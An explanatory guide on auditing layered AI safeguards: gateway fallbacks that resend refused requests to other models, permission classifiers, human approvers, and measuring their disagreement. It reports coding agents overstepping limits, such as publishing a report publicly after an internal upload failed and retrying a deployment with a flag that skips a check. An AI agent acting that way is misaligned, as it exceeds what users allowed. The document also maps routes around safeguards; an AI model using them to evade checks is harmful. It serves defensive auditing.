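# Routing Around Safety Filters When AI Systems Face Several Independent Gatekeepers

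## Several gatekeepers and the difference between needing one approval and needing all

Companies that deploy AI systems usually run several checks before fulfilling a request. A filter may scan the text, the firm that runs the model applies its own rules, and a person may have to approve actions such as deleting files. These checks often give different results for the same request, and the outcome then depends on how the company combines them.

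Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can reach models from three providers through a gateway, which is software that passes each request to a provider and returns the answer. An employee asks how a certain piece of malware spreads. The first provider refuses on policy grounds, so the gateway sends the request to the second, which answers. The employee may never learn that anyone refused. This is an ordinary configuration. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*, a documentation page for one such gateway, describes a setting that moves a request to another provider, for instance from Azure OpenAI to Anthropic, after a content-policy error. Whether the second answer was a mistake depends on the employee's purpose, which the gateway cannot determine. The employee could be a security analyst whom the first provider wrongly turned away, or could be preparing an attack.

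### Gatekeepers and their two kinds of error

A *gatekeeper* is any classifier, policy, permission system or person whose approval can let a request or action proceed. AI systems have four main kinds of gatekeeper.

A moderation classifier is a program that labels text as acceptable or not. MuleSoft, which makes gateway software, documents a policy that checks each prompt with Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service and rejects violating prompts with an error before they reach the model.

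A provider policy is the set of rules that a model's provider enforces on everyone who uses the model. Either the provider's system blocks a request and returns an error or nothing at all, or the model declines in words. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle several media, distinguishes between the two. The difference matters because a gateway that reacts to errors may treat a written refusal as a successful answer.

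An agent, meaning an AI system that acts through tools such as a command line, is also subject to a permission system, which approves or blocks actions rather than text. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent. Harmless actions such as reading files are allowed automatically, and a classifier checks riskier ones before they run. The classifier takes the place of the fourth kind of gatekeeper, the human approver, who does not always pay attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see.

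Every gatekeeper makes two kinds of error. Its *miss rate* is the share of harmful requests it approves, and its *false refusal rate* is the share of legitimate requests it refuses. Anthropic's engineers call these the "false-negative rate" and the "false positive rate", while *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) uses "harmful compliance rate" and "over-refusal rate" for models that answer or decline.

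Across different gatekeepers, the rate of wrongly refusing benign prompts does little to predict the rate of complying with harmful ones (the miss rate), although the two roughly trade off when a single gatekeeper's threshold is adjusted. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 models whose weights anyone can download and found almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B wrongly refused 11.12% of benign prompts and complied with 0.30% of harmful ones. Airavata-7B did worse on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%, and Qwen-2.5-7B did better on both, at 0.80% and 0.16%. An auditor therefore needs both rates for each gatekeeper. The miss rate is less reliable because it depends on a judgment about what counts as harm. When Al Hasan and Biswas had two different AI judges grade the answers, the judges agreed closely on over-refusal and much less on harmful compliance.

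### One approval or all

A single refusal stops a request in an *all-must-approve arrangement*, while a single approval lets it through in an *any-one-suffices arrangement*. The same gatekeepers, with the same error rates, therefore give very different protection under the two arrangements.

The economics paper *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two organisations, each with two fallible reviewers who judge projects good or bad. In the first, called a polyarchy, either reviewer can accept a project, and whatever one rejects goes to the other. In the second, a hierarchy, both must accept it. The polyarchy always accepts more bad projects, and the hierarchy always rejects more good ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer approves 90% of legitimate requests and 10% of harmful ones, and that their errors are independent. If one approval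 is enough, 99% of legitimate requests and 19% of harmful ones get through. If both reviewers must approve, 81% of legitimate requests and 1% of harmful ones get through.

Adding gatekeepers makes a system stricter if all must approve and more permissive if one approval is enough. When all must approve, a new gatekeeper helps to the extent that it catches what the others miss, so the system is safer if gatekeepers have different blind spots. When one approval is enough, that variety makes the system less safe, because a harmful request needs only one gatekeeper with the right blind spot. Sah and Stiglitz note that the chance of a polyarchy accepting a project of any quality approaches certainty with enough reviewers.

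Anthropic's 2026 article illustrates the contrast with data from real gatekeepers. The company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times. The company's permission classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier had allowed. If each command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, 943 would have been blocked. If either approval had been enough, only 137 would have been blocked.

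| Whose approval the command needs | Dangerous commands let through | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| The tester's only | 910 | 86.4% |
| The classifier's only | 116 | 11.0% |
| Both | 110 | 10.4% |
| Either one | 916 | 87.0% |

When either approval suffices, a classifier that stops 89% of dangerous commands contributes nothing, and the pair does slightly worse than the inattentive tester alone. When both must approve, the pair only slightly beats the classifier, because the testers caught so little that the classifier had missed. In either arrangement, a second gatekeeper adds little if it catches only what the first would have caught anyway. The 86.4% may overstate how careless people are with their own systems, because the testers were working in a test environment, not on code they cared about, and Anthropic was assessing its own product. The gap between the last two rows would remain even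 after a substantial correction.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) gives a clearer example of a system in which every gatekeeper must approve. It puts an authorisation checkpoint outside the machine on which an agent runs, so a dangerous tool call must pass both the model's own judgement and the checkpoint. Across eight attack scenarios, the fully evaluated models' refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, but with the checkpoint in place, no dangerous call went through for any model. The paper acknowledges that a checkpoint which denies by default will obviously deny a forbidden tool. The result is still useful because it shows that the checkpoint stopped the large differences between models from affecting the outcome. A requester can exploit those differences when approval from any one gatekeeper is enough.

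Requiring only one approval isn't necessarily a design error. Anthropic deliberately does this inside its own classifier, accepting more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions. A fast first stage clears or flags each action, and a slower second stage re-examines only the flagged ones, so clearance from either stage is enough. Anthropic reports that the second stage cut the false refusal rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary actions, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

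Sah and Stiglitz give a rule for choosing between requiring one approval and requiring all, based on the requests that one gatekeeper approves and another refuses. If fulfilling those requests does more good than harm on average, one approval should suffice; otherwise, all should be required. A second review is more valuable when bad requests are more common or do more harm relative to the benefit of good ones. A company assistant that handles both holiday rotas and laboratory protocols will probably need different approval requirements for different classes of request.

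In Sah and Stiglitz's model, no one chooses which reviewers to send a project to, but that choice matters a great deal for AI systems. They do note that the mix of projects on offer depends partly on how likely each type is to be accepted, which suggests that a lenient arrangement may attract more of the requests it should stop.

Real deployments mix the two arrangements. Within one provider, a request typically has to pass both a filter and the model's own refusal behaviour. Across providers, a gateway like the one in the opening case needs only one provider to approve the request. Sah and Stiglitz call this structure a polyarchy of hierarchies and loosely liken it to a market economy. An auditor who inspects each provider separately will find layered defences everywhere but can still miss that a request has three independent chances to get through. Tightening the strictest provider does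 little to make the whole system safer if the most permissive one doesn't change.

### First choice and resubmission

*Gatekeeper shopping* means choosing a gatekeeper because it is likelier to approve. It happens at two different moments.

With *first choice*, the requester picks a lenient gatekeeper before any gatekeeper has made a decision. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave the same 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models and found that refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. They observe that a researcher who selects a model for such work is in effect making an access-policy decision. Someone who knows these figures and starts with the most permissive model will rarely be refused.

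In *resubmission*, the requester takes a refused request to another gatekeeper or back to the same one. Going back can work because a model's answers are partly random, and because a tired approver may decide differently the second time. The gateway in the opening case resubmits automatically.

A system can catch a request resubmitted after a refusal by recording refusals and showing them to later gatekeepers. This doesn't work when the requester goes to the lenient gatekeeper first, because there is no refusal to record. To prevent that, a designer has to narrow the differences between gatekeepers or stop requesters from choosing among them.

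### Two older relatives from law

Lawyers have long argued about this behaviour under two names. One is *forum shopping*, in which a party chooses the court, certifier or other decision-maker that it expects to decide in its favour. A businessman who feels defamed by an article read in several countries may sue in England, because English libel law has a reputation for favouring claimants. His choice of country changes the judge and the applicable law, but not the article or the complaint.

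*Regulatory arbitrage* means arranging an activity to fall under a lighter rule or regulator without changing its substance. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, locates it in the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment. The legal scholar Victor Fleischer, in an abstract on TaxProf Blog (2010), adds that parties use this gap by restructuring the deal. Cauble (2017), in *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies*, gives the example of a financial instrument that counts as debt for tax purposes and as equity under bank capital requirements, so the issuer gets the better treatment from each authority.

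The forum shopper keeps the case as it is and changes who decides it, while the arbitrageur changes the form of an activity so that a different rule applies. Sending an unchanged prompt to a second AI provider resembles forum shopping. An agent does something closer to regulatory arbitrage when it reaches a forbidden result through a type of action that its permission system restricts less. Under Anthropic's classifier instructions, if an agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the classifier is to judge what the program does, not the innocuous-looking command that starts it. Making every provider apply identical rules would end forum shopping but might not affect regulatory arbitrage.

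Neither practice is wrong by definition. Cauble concludes that inconsistency between two regimes is not necessarily a problem, and a claimant who could lawfully file in several courts has to choose one.

### Who tries another gatekeeper, and why

People often switch between AI systems for reasons unrelated to refusals. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a survey of 170 active users of AI chat services, who used 2.83 platforms on average. Only 17.6% used just one. In *One Is Not Enough*, Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten young adults who already used several models to keep a diary of their AI use for four days. The participants switched models to check a doubtful claim, get a second opinion, save money, or use a model that was better at writing or reasoning. The sample is small and narrow, but these reasons are ordinary enough to be believable. An auditor who treated every second query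 as evasion would mostly flag people who were comparing answers.

People whom a gatekeeper has wrongly refused have a stronger reason to switch providers. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step of an automated research pipeline ends the whole run, even when every other tool is available and the task is routine in the field. For a biologist in that position, trying another provider is the obvious recourse, and often the only one.

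People with harmful aims can take the same route. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked in mid-October 2025 for help planning a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, and OpenAI's investigators found matching hashtags and memes online, with very little engagement. The user's other material mentioned locally run models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Another model may plausibly have helped with the plan, but the report does not establish this, and people could have written the plan unaided. An earlier OpenAI report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), says that threat actors increasingly appear to use several models. In one example, an operation had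 ChatGPT write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. It seems more likely that the operation wanted those tools for their capabilities than because they were less likely to refuse.

Agents also look for ways around a block without intending to evade anyone. Anthropic calls this "overeager" behaviour, in which the agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes beyond what the user would have allowed. In one of the company's incidents, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the permission classifier blocked it. In another, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried it with an option that skips the check. An agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle to finishing its task will routinely resubmit, and monitoring for hostile reasoning will miss this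 behaviour.

Software configured for reliability can also send refused requests to another model. LiteLLM's documentation lists the fallback for content-policy errors beside the fallbacks for over-long prompts and rate limits, and an engineer trying to keep the assistant running may set all of them at once. The same harmful requests then get through as if someone at the company had deliberately decided to retry refused requests, even though nobody did.

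## Finding the paths by which a refused request can still be approved

Staff may not know that a fallback setting retries refused requests, so an auditor has to trace the paths to approval through the configuration. It helps to start from the outcomes the company wants to prevent rather than from its list of filters, because the list only covers the places where somebody has already put a check.

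### The procedure

1. List the outcomes that matter. An outcome is a result in the world, such as customer records leaving the company. "The upload tool runs" is too narrow, because another tool could send the same records.
2. For each outcome, list every route to it, including routes that nobody is supposed to use.
3. For each route, write down the gatekeeper, the rule it applies, who picks the route and what happens after a refusal.
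4. Mark the outcomes for which one approval suffices.

The second step takes the most work. If an answer would be harmful, every model the requester can reach is a route. To find these routes, the auditor needs the gateway's model list, a list of applications with a built-in model, and the API keys the company has issued, which let software call a model directly. If an action would be harmful, it is easier to start from what the action requires. For example, sending out customer records requires read access to the records and an external connection, so any tool, script or agent with both is a route. Employees may also have personal accounts with other providers. The company can't close those routes, but they belong on the list because they limit what an internal fix can achieve.

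In the third step, the requester, an administrator or the software may pick the route. A requester who picks it can go to the lenient gatekeeper first. After a refusal, the request may end, software may pass it on, the requester may ask again, or a person may overrule the refusal. The auditor should also record what happens when a gatekeeper gives no answer, since vendors handle this in opposite ways. OpenAI's guardrails library, which adds checks to model calls, lets a request continue by default if a check fails to run, for instance because its configuration names an invalid model. A strict setting raises an error instead. In Anthropic's Claude Code, an action doesn't run if the server that should review it returns no verdict.

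A request can be approved if it satisfies every gatekeeper on at least one route. In the fourth step, the auditor therefore checks whether any gatekeeper is on every route to an outcome and has a rule that covers that outcome. If there is one, its refusal is final as long as the requester can't ask again and nobody can overrule it. If there is none, the auditor gives the outcome the mark.

Suppose a company filter F checks every request that goes through a gateway to providers P and Q. If F refuses a request, it is blocked on both routes, but if only P refuses it, it can still succeed through Q. Then a developer gets a key that reaches P directly. A request can now succeed if P approves it or if both F and Q do, since (F ∧ P) ∨ (F ∧ Q) ∨ P reduces to P ∨ (F ∧ Q). The filter no longer stops anything that P would accept, although nobody has changed it and it still checks every request through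 the gateway.

An audit should test the system as well as read its configuration, because defaults change between versions. Earlier releases of LiteLLM would fall back to a model the caller had no permission to use, whereas the current release skips it. LiteLLM recommends testing the content-policy fallback outside production, with a request that the first provider rejects. The audit should record software versions, and someone should repeat the tests after an upgrade.

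### Fallback lists in model gateways

Providers report policy violations in different ways, so LiteLLM converts their reports into one type of error that a single fallback rule can cover. It then tries the models on a fallback list in order. An administrator normally writes the list, but the calling application can also supply fallbacks with a request and so choose which models are tried. An administrator can switch fallbacks off for a particular key. A caller can also switch them off for a single request, but that doesn't restrain a caller who wants the fallback.

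Before each fallback, LiteLLM checks that the caller's key has access to the next model. Unless an administrator has turned this check off, anyone whose refused request reaches the second provider could have sent it there directly. Deleting the fallback list stops the automatic resubmission, but callers can still send requests to the second model themselves. To close the route, the administrator must also remove that model from the key's permissions.

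Some gateways treat refusals like any other failure. According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* documentation, any error, whether downtime or a moderation flag, by default moves a request to the next model on a list the requester supplies. OpenRouter also accepts a "fallbacks" setting in the same form as Anthropic's, but it carries out the fallback itself, and does so after rate limits and outages as well as refusals. A team that moves its code from Anthropic's service to OpenRouter could therefore keep the same setting but get different fallback behavior.

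A gateway's own filters can have the same problem. LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* describes two ways to combine automatic checks. Under a simple policy, all the checks run and any failure blocks the request. In a pipeline, the administrator chooses what happens after each check passes or fails. One documented pipeline runs a fast filter first and sends any request that fails to a stricter filter. If the stricter filter approves the request, it goes through.

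In this setup, the strict filter checks only requests that the fast filter rejected, so adding it lets more requests through. This may be worthwhile if the fast filter often refuses acceptable requests, which is why Claude Code's permission classifier has a similar second stage. To catch harmful requests that the fast filter missed, a company should instead send the strict filter the requests that passed. Another of LiteLLM's examples runs the same filter twice to get past timeouts and rate limits. The settings for each step distinguish only between passing and failing, so an auditor should test whether a genuine refusal also gets a second try.

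### Falling back to a weaker model

A configuration file identifies a fallback by little more than the name of the model to try next, so it doesn't show whether that model is as capable as the one that refused. When a gateway passes a refused request to an equally capable model from a provider with looser rules, the request is more likely to succeed, and the answer is as dangerous as the first model's would have been. The refusal fallbacks for Claude models can instead pass the request to a less capable Claude model, whose answer should be less useful to someone with harmful aims.

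The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* describes how refused requests can be retried in Inspect, the institute's software for running evaluations. When a safety classifier on the requested Claude model declines a request, Anthropic's server retries it on another model before returning a response. Only a classifier's refusal triggers the retry. The developer can name up to three fallback models, all from the list Anthropic permits for the requested model.

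Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the company sets safeguards for each model and policy category "in line with the model's capability". A developer can let Anthropic choose the fallback model based on the category of the refusal, but the refusal stands if that category has no recommended fallback. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 can fall back to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5; Opus 5 can fall back to Opus 4.8; and Sonnet 5.5 can fall back to Sonnet 5. The UK institute's page gives Opus 4.8 as the only target for Fable 5, so an auditor should check the provider's own list.

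This is still an any-one-suffices arrangement, since the second model can answer what the first refused. The expected harm from a refused request is the chance that the fallback answers it multiplied by the harm the answer would do. Looser rules raise that chance without changing the harm, while a weaker model is meant to reduce the harm. A weaker model might be little help in finding a new software flaw but adequate for writing a convincing phishing email, so the auditor has to test the fallback model on the outcome in question. Anthropic's list of targets also restricts only Anthropic's own mechanism, and a gateway in front of it could still send the refused request to another company.

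Anthropic didn't make every safeguard on Fable 5 visible at first. Fortune (2026) reported that the model openly redirected users to a less powerful one for cybersecurity and biology, but that a restriction on AI development invisibly weakened its answers. Anthropic then promised visible fallbacks for those requests too. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the company said visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, but called its choice of invisible ones "the wrong tradeoff". Visible fallbacks are clearly better for an audit, because a silently weakened answer leaves no refusal to trace. However, a requester who sees a fallback also knows when to try somewhere else.

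Anthropic's current responses contain a fairly full record, including the name of the model that answered. When one model declines and another takes over, a marker identifies both and gives the category of the refusal if there is one, although the UK institute's page describes that category as unavailable after a successful fallback. A separate usage list includes every attempt. For about an hour after a fallback, later turns of the conversation can go straight to the fallback model. Those turns have no marker because no model declined them, but the usage list still identifies them.

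The company using the model has to save this information and look for it. A classifier's refusal arrives as a successful response, so monitoring based on error rates will miss it. Anthropic recommends logging one event for each refusal and another for each answer from a fallback model. It also charges for some refusals, including those in biology, where it measures few false positives. Anthropic says the charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and they do make repeated attempts slightly more expensive.

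LiteLLM's spend log is less informative because its two fallback fields record only the number of fallback attempts and the model group the caller first requested. They show that another model answered, but not whether the first one refused or was overloaded.

| | LiteLLM content-policy fallback | OpenRouter model list | Anthropic server-side refusal fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A content-policy error | By default, any error, including a moderation flag | A safety classifier's refusal only |
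| Who picks the next model | The administrator or the calling application | The requester | Anthropic, or the developer from Anthropic's list |
| What the record shows | Number of fallback attempts, model group first requested and model group that answered | Model that answered | Every attempt, the models on both sides of the handoff and any refusal category |

### Interfaces, tools and sub-agents

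The same model can have different gatekeepers depending on how a person reaches it. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an automatic reviewer called Auto-review. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, applications that developers build with the company's programming interface or agent toolkit don't inherit this reviewer, so developers must add their own review. An auditor who checks the model only through Codex will miss these applications. Refusal rates can also differ between interfaces, which auditors can find out only by measuring them.

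Claude Code's gatekeeper also depends on the interface. According to Anthropic's documentation, an interactive terminal session in recent versions starts in auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions. A scripted run with no mode set starts in Manual mode, and any call that needs approval fails unless a rule or another configured approver allows it. During an interactive session, the user can switch between the two modes to choose whether the classifier or the user reviews the next command, even if most people switch for convenience. Administrators can disable auto mode.

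Permission rules are another common source of gaps because people usually write them for one tool at a time. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a deny rule that matches a call beats any allow rule, and every part of a compound command needs permission. But a rule for one tool may not cover other ways of doing the same thing. A rule against reading a folder covers the built-in file tools and the file commands that Claude Code recognises, but not every process that can reach the folder. Limiting the web-fetching tool to certain sites doesn't limit which sites the agent can reach from the command line. The University of Vermont likewise warns in its guidance that a control on one path to a file doesn't automatically cover another. A sandbox, in which the operating system restricts what a program can reach, closes more of these routes because it doesn't depend on how the agent words a command.

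Rules may not carry over between products either. In Cowork, a mode of Anthropic's desktop app, shell commands go through a different tool from the one in Claude Code. A rule that denies the whole shell tool still applies there, but Anthropic doesn't promise the same for narrower rules, so an auditor should test them. Allow rules don't carry over. On a machine with neither centrally managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login, an installed extension can approve a call that a deny rule refuses, so an auditor should count such extensions as gatekeepers and check them too.

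Some allow rules let commands bypass a gatekeeper. A rule that permits any command beginning with "python", for example, would let an agent run almost anything without review. Anthropic suspends such broad rules in auto mode so that these commands don't skip the classifier, but the rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. The auditor therefore has to check each mode a user can select.

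Agents can also find routes that no auditor has listed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

An agent can delegate part of its task to another agent, and checks on the first don't necessarily apply to the second. In OpenAI's agent toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer, so neither covers the middle agent in a chain of three. A check attached to a tool runs when an agent calls that tool, so OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to any tool that has side effects. Requests for human approval also work after one agent hands off to another, and the whole run pauses until someone answers.

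Anthropic's sub-agents in Claude Code go through the same checks as the main agent, with extra classifiers at the handoffs. The classifier at delegation can deny the task, but the one at return can only warn, so an auditor should record them as different gatekeepers. Anthropic also warns that the refusal fallback setting on a main request doesn't extend to model calls that a tool makes while it runs. The same question could therefore get an answer from a fallback model in the main agent and a final refusal in a sub-agent.

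### People who can overrule a classifier

Users can often approve an action that a classifier has refused. According to Claude Almanac, an unofficial copy of the Claude Code documentation, actions that the classifier denies appear in a list, from which the user can retry them with manual approval. Whether a denied action stays blocked then depends on the user's judgement. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, though they might have been more careful if they had known that a classifier had denied the commands.

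Letting people overrule a classifier is reasonable because classifiers often refuse legitimate work. The audit should check whether the person who approves a refused request is also the person who made it. If so, the refusal in effect only gives that person a chance to reconsider. A separate reviewer gives more protection, especially with enough information to judge the action. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the exact action and only the context needed to evaluate it, recording the decision, and blocking the action if the review times out.

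A person's refusal can also leave other routes open. When a Claude Code user refuses an action and adds a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason and keeps working. If the user refuses without a comment in the main conversation, the agent's turn ends. The agent may therefore try something else after the more helpful reply, the one with a comment, unless the refusal rules out the outcome by every route. An auditor who wrote only "user can refuse" in the table would miss this difference.

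### A filled-in audit for a fictional deployment

Penmarrow Assays is a fictional laboratory company with 80 employees. Its chat assistant reaches two providers through a gateway, and employees can also choose the provider from a menu. A company filter checks every chat prompt, but only for personal data, so it doesn't count as a gatekeeper for dangerous protocols. The developers use a coding agent, and a separate reporting agent has a sub-agent send its emails.

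The auditor marks two of the three outcomes, the dangerous protocol and the customer records. Tightening the first provider's rules wouldn't block the protocol while the second provider's rules stay the same, and removing the automatic fallback would still leave the menu. The customer records are more urgent because the email route has no gatekeeper. A stricter classifier on the coding agent wouldn't affect that route. The production database passes the test because only one tool has the credential to delete it, and that tool needs two approvals.

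| Outcome (fictional) | Route | Gatekeeper and rule | Who picks the route | After a refusal | Does one approval suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee obtains a dangerous laboratory protocol | Chat through provider 1 | Provider 1's policy: strict on hazardous biology | Gateway default or employee | Gateway sends the request to provider 2 | Yes, from either provider |
| | Chat through provider 2 | Provider 2's policy: looser on hazardous biology | Gateway after a refusal, or employee from the menu | Request ends, but the employee can ask again | |
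| Customer records leave the company | Coding agent's upload tool | Classifier: blocks transfers to unknown sites | Agent | The developer who gave the task can approve it | Yes, and the email route needs none |
| | Coding agent's command line | Same classifier and rule | Agent | The developer who gave the task can approve it | |
| | Reporting sub-agent's email tool | None: the input check covers only the first agent | Reporting agent | No check, so no refusal | |
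| Someone deletes the production database | Deployment tool, the only holder of the credential | Classifier: blocks deletion without a change ticket. On-call engineer: confirms the ticket | Developer or agent | Request ends, and neither gatekeeper can overrule the other. A new attempt needs a new ticket | No, both must approve |

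## Measuring how much the gatekeepers disagree

Tracing the routes shows where a single approval is enough, but not how much gets through. At Penmarrow Assays, the fictional laboratory company, the gateway sends a protocol question to provider 2 when provider 1 refuses it. This fallback changes nothing if both providers refuse the same questions, but if provider 2 answers a third of what provider 1 refuses, it undoes much of provider 1's caution. To measure the effect, the auditor has to send both providers the same questions and compare their decisions on each one.

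### The procedure

1. Build one set of harmful and legitimate test items for each outcome that the audit marked. At least two people should label every item before any gatekeeper sees it, using the company's own rules. Items they can't agree on go into a separate group.
2. Send every item, in identical wording, to every gatekeeper, by the route that requesters use. Switch off automatic fallbacks first, or a refusal from one provider may come back as an answer from another.
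3. Repeat each item at least five times with each gatekeeper, and keep every result.
4. Report each gatekeeper's miss rate and false refusal rate, the agreement between each pair, the share of harmful items that at least one gatekeeper approved, and the share that all of them approved.

When one approval is enough, the system's miss rate is the share of harmful items that at least one gatekeeper approved, and the system wrongly refuses only the legitimate items that every gatekeeper refused. When all gatekeepers must approve, the miss rate is the share of harmful items that every gatekeeper approved, but the system wrongly refuses any legitimate item that even one gatekeeper refused.

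Each gatekeeper should judge each item at least five times. The most dangerous items should get more runs, because a gatekeeper that approves an item one time in ten will refuse it in all five runs 59% of the time. Auditors often reduce the repeats to a majority vote, which describes a gatekeeper's usual decision but discards the rare approvals. If requesters can ask again, the auditor should also count every item that got through even once. The auditor also needs enough items, because even if none of 100 harmful items gets through, the true miss rate could still be about 3%.

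When a gatekeeper answers in prose, someone has to decide whether the answer is a refusal. Plain refusals are easy to identify. Weidener and colleagues used a panel of three AI judges to classify the answers to their protein-design prompts, and on a sample of 150 answers the panel agreed with a simple search for refusal phrases 97.3% of the time. Answers that give a little help along with warnings are much harder to classify, and the auditor should count them separately.

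### Why accuracy hides the figure that matters

Suppose gatekeepers A and B see the same 100 harmful items and each wrongly approves 20, of which 12 are the same.

| | B approves | B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| A refuses | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A and B make the same decision on 84 of the 100 items, but two gatekeepers that each approved 20% of items at random would agree on about 68, by both approving 4 and both refusing 64. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this chance agreement. In the notation of *HumanVQA* (2026), a study that compares AI models with people, κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For A and B, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means identical decisions, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less. Researchers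 usually call values below 0.2 slight and values above 0.6 substantial.

Now keep both miss rates at 20% and change only how many of the misses are the same.

| Harmful items both approve | At least one approves | Kappa | Accuracy of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 12 | 28 | 0.50 | 80% |
| 4 | 36 | 0.00 | 80% |
| 0 | 40 | −0.25 | 80% |

Average accuracy is the same in every row, but the system lets through twice as much in the last row as in the first. Accuracy also combines the two kinds of error, so a gatekeeper that refuses too much can score the same as one that approves too much.

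Kappa falls when nearly all the items get the same label, because chance agreement is then high. In *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, two annotators agreed less often on whether a response was safe (85.83%) than on whether it was a refusal (90.83%), but kappa was higher for safety (0.714) than for refusals (0.669). When they labelled the variety of Arabic, which was nearly always the same one, they agreed 98.12% of the time, but kappa was only 0.419. The auditor should therefore print the raw table beside the kappa.

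Pooling harmful and legitimate items causes the opposite problem. Suppose two gatekeepers each miss 20% of harmful items and refuse 20% of legitimate ones, and their errors are independent. Kappa is 0 on the harmful items and 0 on the legitimate ones, but 0.36 on an equal mixture, because both gatekeepers are usually right. Only the kappa for the harmful items helps an auditor determine whether the gatekeepers miss the same things.

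Kappa also doesn't show which gatekeeper is more lenient. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the human testers and the permission classifier made the same decision on 247 of 1,053 commands, which gives a kappa of 0.02. The testers were more lenient, but kappa would be the same if the two had swapped decisions. With three or more gatekeepers, the pairwise kappas don't determine the share of items that at least one gatekeeper approves, so the auditor has to count it from the item-by-item record.

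### How far apart commercial services are

Researchers have made several such comparisons. These measure the opportunity to shop around but not how often people do it, because none followed a requester from a refusal to a second gatekeeper. Many of the models tested have since been replaced, so the results are a better guide to how large disagreements can be than to which product is lenient today.

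Between March and August 2024, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services that score text for hate speech (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025). They used four datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The table shows two of them: 50,000 longer comments in which the hate is explicit, and 7,800 machine-generated sentences in which it is mostly implied.

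| Service | False refusal rate, explicit | Miss rate, explicit | False refusal rate, implied | Miss rate, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | – | – |
| Perspective (Google's Jigsaw) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

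The two blanks are there because OpenAI's published error rates for the implied set work out to an accuracy of about 81%, while the paper gives 70.3%.

On implied hate, Google's service and Perspective have almost the same accuracy (62.7% and 61.6%), but Perspective misses more than twice as much of it. A company comparing only their accuracy would not see this difference. Which service is most lenient also depends on the type of content. Microsoft's service missed the most explicit hate, while Perspective missed the most implied hate among the four services with usable figures. An auditor who tests only one type of content may therefore tighten the wrong gatekeeper.

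These rates also show why the item-by-item record is necessary. If a comment needed approval from only one of the five services, at least 28.1% of the explicit hate would get through, because Microsoft's service alone approved that much. The figure could be as high as 84.5% if no two services missed the same comment, and the published rates aren't enough to narrow that range. If all five had to approve, at most 1.8% would get through, but at least 58.4% of legitimate comments would be blocked, because Google's service alone refused that many.

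Models can disagree even more about legitimate requests. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models a set of protein-design prompts that included 47 benign ones, about human proteins with no biosecurity flag. They gave each prompt to each model five times. Refusal rates on the benign prompts ranged from 0.0% to 91.5%. Thirteen models refused 6.0% or less, and the other six refused at least 32.3%. If one of those six wrongly refuses a biologist's request, another model will therefore almost always answer it. Refusal rates can also change between versions of a model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the benign prompts and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 76.6%, so a measurement made before an upgrade may be badly wrong after it.

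Adding gatekeepers increases the chance that some pair of them conflicts. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (Smith, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings from three companies that tell advertisers whether a page is safe to advertise on. The sample was 4,352 articles from established news sites. The companies conflicted on 22.98% of the articles that two of them had rated and 41.57% of the articles that all three had rated. The articles with three ratings may differ from those with two, so the third company may not account for the whole rise. These are mature commercial products judging ordinary journalism, yet 43.99% of the rated articles were called unsafe by at least one of them.

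### Different rules, different thresholds and random variation

Gatekeepers disagree because they apply different rules, set different thresholds under similar rules, or decide partly at random. The auditor needs to know which cause is at work, since changing a threshold won't help if two gatekeepers apply different rules.

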